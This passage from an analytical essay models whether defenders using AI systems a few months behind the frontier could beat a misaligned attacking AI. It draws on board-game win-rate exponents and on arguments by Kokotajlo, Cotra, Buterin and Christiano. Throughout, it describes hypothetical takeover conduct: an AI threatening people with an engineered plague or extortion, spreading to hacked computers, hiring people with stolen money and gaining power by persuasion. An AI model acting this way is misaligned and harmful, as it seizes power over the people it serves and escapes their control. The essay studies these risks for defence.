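The 15-fold growth rate is an assumption. The growth rates in Fogelson and colleagues' illustration imply 11.4-fold growth a year for the leader, or 3.8-fold without its extra spending. The table shows the frontier system's win rate at these growth rates and with other exponents. The exponent of 0.55 comes from Connect Four and Pentago, and an exponent of 3 represents a much more decisive contest.

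| Yearly growth in effective compute | Exponent m | 3-month lag | 4-month lag | 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8-fold | 1.25 | 60% | 64% | 70% |
| 11.4-fold | 1.25 | 68% | 73% | 82% |
| 15-fold | 1.25 | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| 15-fold | 0.55 | 59% | 62% | 68% |
| 15-fold | 3 | 88% | 94% | 98% |

The exponent matters more than the growth rate over this range. With a six-month lag and 15-fold growth, the defenders win 32% of games at the lowest exponent and 2% at the highest.

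In the main example, halving the lag from six months to three roughly doubles the defenders' chance of winning, from 16% to 30%, but there is no sharp boundary between a safe lag and a hopeless one. Kokotajlo may still be right that six months is too long, but only because of something board games leave out, such as sabotage.

These gaps are also much wider than those between the best chess engines. An 84% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 294 Elo points, while Stockfish leads Reckless by 63. In the main example, a 63-point lead corresponds to a lag of only five or six weeks. If the Hex exponent is even roughly right, a TCEC final is therefore a poor model of a defender six months behind.

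Jones's result may not apply to conflict between AI systems. The programs Jones tested differed only in their networks and how long they trained, while a year of progress in AI also brings new training methods and new kinds of tools. The exponent also varied between board games, and nobody has measured it for attack and defence.

Progress in a real conflict might also be less smooth. Jones wondered whether his programs would suddenly improve after reaching a key insight. They didn't, but he warned that this could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. If a frontier system discovered a new kind of attack, its chance of winning might make a jump that no formula fitted to earlier results would predict.

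### If AI speeds up AI research

The win rates in the table are based on a steady pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. She argues that if AI enormously accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could mean a much larger gap in capability. Other companies' systems might then be useless for defence, and people would have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI.

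If progress became ten times faster, effective compute would grow 15-fold about every five weeks. Defenders six months behind would then win about one game in 22 million with the Hex exponent, or one in 1,700 with the lower exponent from Connect Four. To get back to a 16% chance with the Hex exponent, they would have to cut the lag to 18 days.

The lead needed to dominate might shrink as research speeds up. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain the ability to dominate the world even if AI progressed fairly gradually. During the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead was plausibly enough to dominate. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough.

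He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage) that this argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every AI project keeps its discoveries secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas but not in time.

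If the projects share most of their ideas, the lead in months shrinks. Kokotajlo gives the example of a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. Its rivals benefit from the same research, so they speed up almost as much as the leader, and its lead falls dramatically.

A fixed six-month lag therefore assumes secrecy. If research became ten times faster and the lag shrank from six months to 18 days, the defenders would be no worse off. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company with about 30% of the important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage.

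Buterin had made a similar point about rates of growth in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. If all AI systems grow exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, even a small lead makes the ratio grow. In the worst case, the first project to make a great leap uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else can. He also says in *My response to AI 2027* that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. He and Kokotajlo therefore agree that a large lead is dangerous, and disagree mainly about whether defenders can avoid facing one.

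Kokotajlo has since proposed a way to keep the lead small. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, he describes an agreement called Plan A. Under it, the US and China would prohibit rapid AI-driven research and make companies publish their training methods. Companies in several countries could then catch up with the leader. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies would not have to publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

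Plan A would both slow progress and shorten the lag, and each change would help the defenders in the illustration. But Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

Cotra thinks keeping companies level has a drawback, because a closer race leaves them less time to work on alignment and control. One of her suggestions is to make companies sell outsiders access to any model they use internally, which would leave defenders with almost no lag. But if the newest model were the attacker, defenders would be relying on that same model to protect them.

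### Starting with more resources

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines that a misaligned AI starts with 1% of the world's resources, such as money, factories and computers, and people have the other 99%. Suppose people divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If each group can copy the AI's methods of gaining influence, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving people with 99% of the total. Christiano credits this symmetry argument to Jessica Taylor. The strategy-stealing assumption is his name for the premise that people can copy the AI's methods.

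The copying works only if people have AI that is as capable as the attacker's and does what they want. Christiano thinks the lack of aligned AI is the most important way the assumption could fail, and he lists ten others. For example, an AI could threaten people with an engineered plague that wouldn't harm the AI itself, although it might depend on fragile infrastructure. It could threaten to destroy the world unless it got half of everything, a threat that people who care about the world cannot copy. An AI might also put everything it has into gaining future influence, and if people devoted only a tenth of their resources to this, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

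Christiano concludes that the assumption is close enough to true to be a useful starting point, though it is not strictly true. He adds that a large majority can stop a harmful minority instead of copying it.

Extra resources could also offset a lag in capability. In Hex, a program with a tenth of its opponent's training could match it by using 15 times the compute per move. If the same trade-off held in a conflict and training compute grew 15-fold a year, defenders with 99 times the attacker's computing power could be about 17 months behind and still match it. If progress were ten times faster, that margin would shrink to seven or eight weeks. Both figures are optimistic, because longer searches eventually stopped helping the Hex programs.

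The attacker in *AI 2027*, however, doesn't start with 1% of the resources. By the time it strikes, it has an army and the trust of its company and the US government. As Kokotajlo puts it, the AI is the better player and has the better hand of cards. In handicap matches, the weaker engine got the extra pieces, but an AI that gains power peacefully before it attacks could have both more resources and more skill than the defenders.

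Legal limits may also keep defenders from using all their capabilities. otto.barten and Martin point out that people who run a defensive AI must obey the law, while an attacking AI can spread to any computer it can hack and hire people with stolen money. A private security company may have few legal ways to act outside its clients' computers. The police can act only after someone breaks the law, and only within their own territory. An army that acts abroad may start a war. If an AI gained power entirely by legal means, such as persuasion, the police would have no grounds to stop it.

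The law can also help defenders by giving them open access to money, staff, communication channels and the cooperation of the authorities. otto.barten and Martin do not claim to know which side has the advantage overall. They recommend several layers of imperfect defence, but warn that these may not help if winning in a single domain is enough for a takeover. For example, an AI that gained control of a weapon of mass destruction might not need to defeat the defences against hacking or disease.

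### Whether defenders need the attacker's abilities

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that, to protect people indefinitely from misaligned AI, a defensive AI would need broadly all the abilities of the systems it defends against. It might be more or less skilled than those systems, and it might need other abilities as well. The paper therefore argues against defending with an AI that lacks the dangerous abilities, though that might seem safer.

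Computer security is one of the essay's examples. Hackers and security staff both need to understand programming, operating systems and networks, and both search for flaws in much the same way, although hackers want to exploit the flaws and security staff want to fix them. Conflicts that look unequal overall can also contain equal ones. When an occupying army fights guerrillas, for example, each side may need soldiers who can win a gunfight.

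The essay also gives a reason to doubt the thesis. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, so a defender has to make sure that none exist. But the defender can sometimes rule out a whole category of flaws without finding each one. With formal verification, for example, programmers prove mathematically that software cannot fail in certain ways, which takes very different skills from hacking. Buterin's air filters would work similarly, since the people who install them don't need to know which virus is coming.

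The essay's conclusion that weak AI cannot defend against strong AI goes further than the thesis, which allows two systems to have the same kinds of ability at different levels. In the few cyber-range exercises with the small model alias2-mini, it attacked very poorly but often defended as well as Opus 4.6. These results support the thesis more for active defence than for preparation.

Buterin prefers defence that relies on preparation. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a system built for hunting. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better when it is feasible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers rather than giving everyone body armour. He puts superintelligence in the same category as murder. He says it might be acceptable for some weaker AIs to be misaligned, but the most powerful ones must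 be aligned.
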